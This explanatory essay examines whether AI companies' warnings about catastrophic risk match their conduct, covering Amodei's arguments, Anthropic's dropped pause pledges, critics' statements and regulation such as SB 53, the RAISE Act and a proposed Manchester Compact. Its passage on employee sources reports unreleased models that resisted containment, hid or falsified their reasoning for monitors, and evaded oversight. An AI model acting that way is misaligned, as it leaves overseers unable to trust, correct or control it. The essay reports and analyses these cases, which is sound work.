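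In January 2026 Amodei justified building the technology despite these beliefs by arguing that stopping it, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He said the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company refuses to build it, others will do so almost as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue, and nobody has a way to make them stop. He proposed instead that democracies deny those states advanced chips. This would give the democracies a lead of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully.

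Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He objects to comparing AI development to a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, where people can only decide whether to play. A careful company can test its models better, study how they work internally, and hold one back if something seems wrong. If the company also makes money, rivals may copy its methods, a process he calls a "race to the top".

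This argument is reasonable but depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a careless company would build superintelligence with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a careful company whose version would carry a 10% chance joins the race. If each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls to 15%. But if the extra competition makes both companies hurry and adds five percentage points to each one's risk, the total is back to 20%. If it adds more than that, the careful company has increased the risk by joining. Nobody has measured this effect, and the founders of a careful company would find it hard to judge impartially.

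By September 2026, Amodei himself thought that being careful was not enough. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. Altman and Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, responded favorably. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) treated their responses as a sign that support for a global slowdown was growing.

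This was a large change from January, although Amodei never called for a complete stop and still expected progress to "seem fast". It also weakens the argument that rapid development is inevitable. If the heads of three leading American developers all want to go more slowly, they could partly solve the problem of competition between their companies by agreeing to slow down or asking for a law. China remains an obstacle, but the chip controls that Amodei supports are meant to give American developers enough of a lead to slow down.

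### Is the talk of danger marketing?

A warning that a product could end civilization appeals to investors in a company with large losses because it implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, even though it is an unusual way to sell the product to customers. Quartz described Amodei's January warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital".

The timing of some statements supports the suspicion that they serve commercial interests. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* notes that OpenAI published its plan for broad benefit on the same day it filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which made the plan read more like public relations. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar point about Amodei's call to slow down. Anthropic was then preparing its own listing, telling investors about a potential market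 of $30 trillion, and ahead of OpenAI. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but concludes that companies should not set the pace.

Marketing cannot fully explain developers' warnings about AI, because Altman, Amodei and Hinton had no chatbot to promote when they first raised their concerns or, in Hinton's case, made them widely known. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei worked on AI safety in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger.

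Warnings can also hurt the developers who give them, because a government might believe them. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) traces six months at Anthropic that began with Amodei's 19,000-word essay and ended with the government's June order against two of the company's models. Developers who wanted only to impress investors could talk about cures and growth without mentioning extinction. But Amodei's reason in 2024 for saying little about AI's benefits was that companies that dwell on them sound like propagandists.

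The commercial motive probably explains when companies speak and what they emphasize better than it explains what they believe. It applies to the hopes they express at least as much as to the fears. Sincere beliefs can also be wrong. People who have spent their careers on a technology tend to think it important, and most people who doubted that AGI was possible didn't join companies founded to build it.

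### Does their conduct match their words?

Developers' actions are better evidence of their beliefs than their statements are. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules for itself, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to unilateral pauses.

The serious argument for the change is again that less careful rivals would carry on anyway. Amodei also complained in a footnote to his January essay that the policy often drew lines that seemed important beforehand but turned out to be "silly in retrospect". But a promise to pause is useful mainly when it is hard to keep. If every company will pause only when the others do, none will pause unless somebody coordinates them. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise is therefore a stronger argument for binding rules than those in its own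 essays.

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center says in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that the statement was meant to challenge the gap between the company's safety branding and its behavior. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, according to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026).

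Such a broad coalition is good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but weaker evidence that its AI is dangerous. Nate Soares, who signed, thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, while Verdon wants more AI, sooner. They can both object to one company gathering so much power without agreeing about anything else. Some signatories also run or helped found rival AI companies. The central charge still describes Anthropic accurately, since the company warns about self-improving AI and competes to build it. Amodei argues that a careful company ought to do both, so the dispute depends on how competition affects risk, which nobody has measured.

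Constantin also reports the accusation that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's pacing essay were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a draft bill shows legislators what a company is asking for, and that Anthropic asked for too little. Cimino's explanation may well be true, but the company was telling the public that AI must slow down while the draft it gave legislators did not require it.

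The companies' own employees are perhaps the most interesting sources, because they have seen the unreleased models and many would lose money if development stopped. Mills reports that many of them no longer think these models can be released safely. The models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will put profit first.

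These sources are anonymous, and Mills does not say what share of the staff they represent. Worried employees are also more likely than satisfied ones to call a reporter. But more than two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, and their accounts fit the published finding that some newer models are better at evading monitors.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. Both replies are partly reassuring. A delay is a real sacrifice in a race this close, and Anthropic is right that a model can do harm inside the company that built it. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a hack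 of the AI company Hugging Face, to unreleased models. But this risk is also a reason to worry about a plan that keeps the strongest models where outsiders cannot examine them.

### Laws and agreements on the scale of the claims

If developers are right about the stakes, governments should regulate frontier AI at least as strictly as new drugs or nuclear power plants, which need approval before anyone can sell or run them. In most places, governments do not. Amodei thinks AI is moving much faster than politics, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) he compares the problem to two hobbits trying to hurry Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

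In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark chairs, published the strictest widely supported proposal, a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The proposal fits the claimed stakes better than any current law, and it avoids OpenAI's objection to stopping forever because it sets conditions for starting again. But nobody knows in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, so a working ban would also have to restrict less capable systems.

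American states have chosen a much milder approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $1 million in revenue every five minutes. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that companies like itself should accept audits. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

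These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing rather than restrict it. Amodei supported the California and New York laws for that reason. He thinks governments should start with transparency because many people still doubt the danger, and badly designed rules could waste effort and discredit better ones. Stricter rules could follow if the evidence gets stronger. This approach is sensible if dangerous abilities appear slowly enough for legislators to react, but much less so if AI is already advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, as he wrote eight months later.

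State laws also cannot bind developers in other countries. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", an agreement among nations that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it as G20 president in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could address the fear that a country's caution only helps its rivals.

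The Baruch Plan failed partly because neither superpower would give up an advantage first, and countries that lead in AI will also be tempted to keep theirs. A statement of principles is easier to sign than Baruch's proposal was, because countries give up less by signing it. Altman and Pachocki had wanted an international body to have the power to slow development, but that power is not among the four subjects on Burnham's list.
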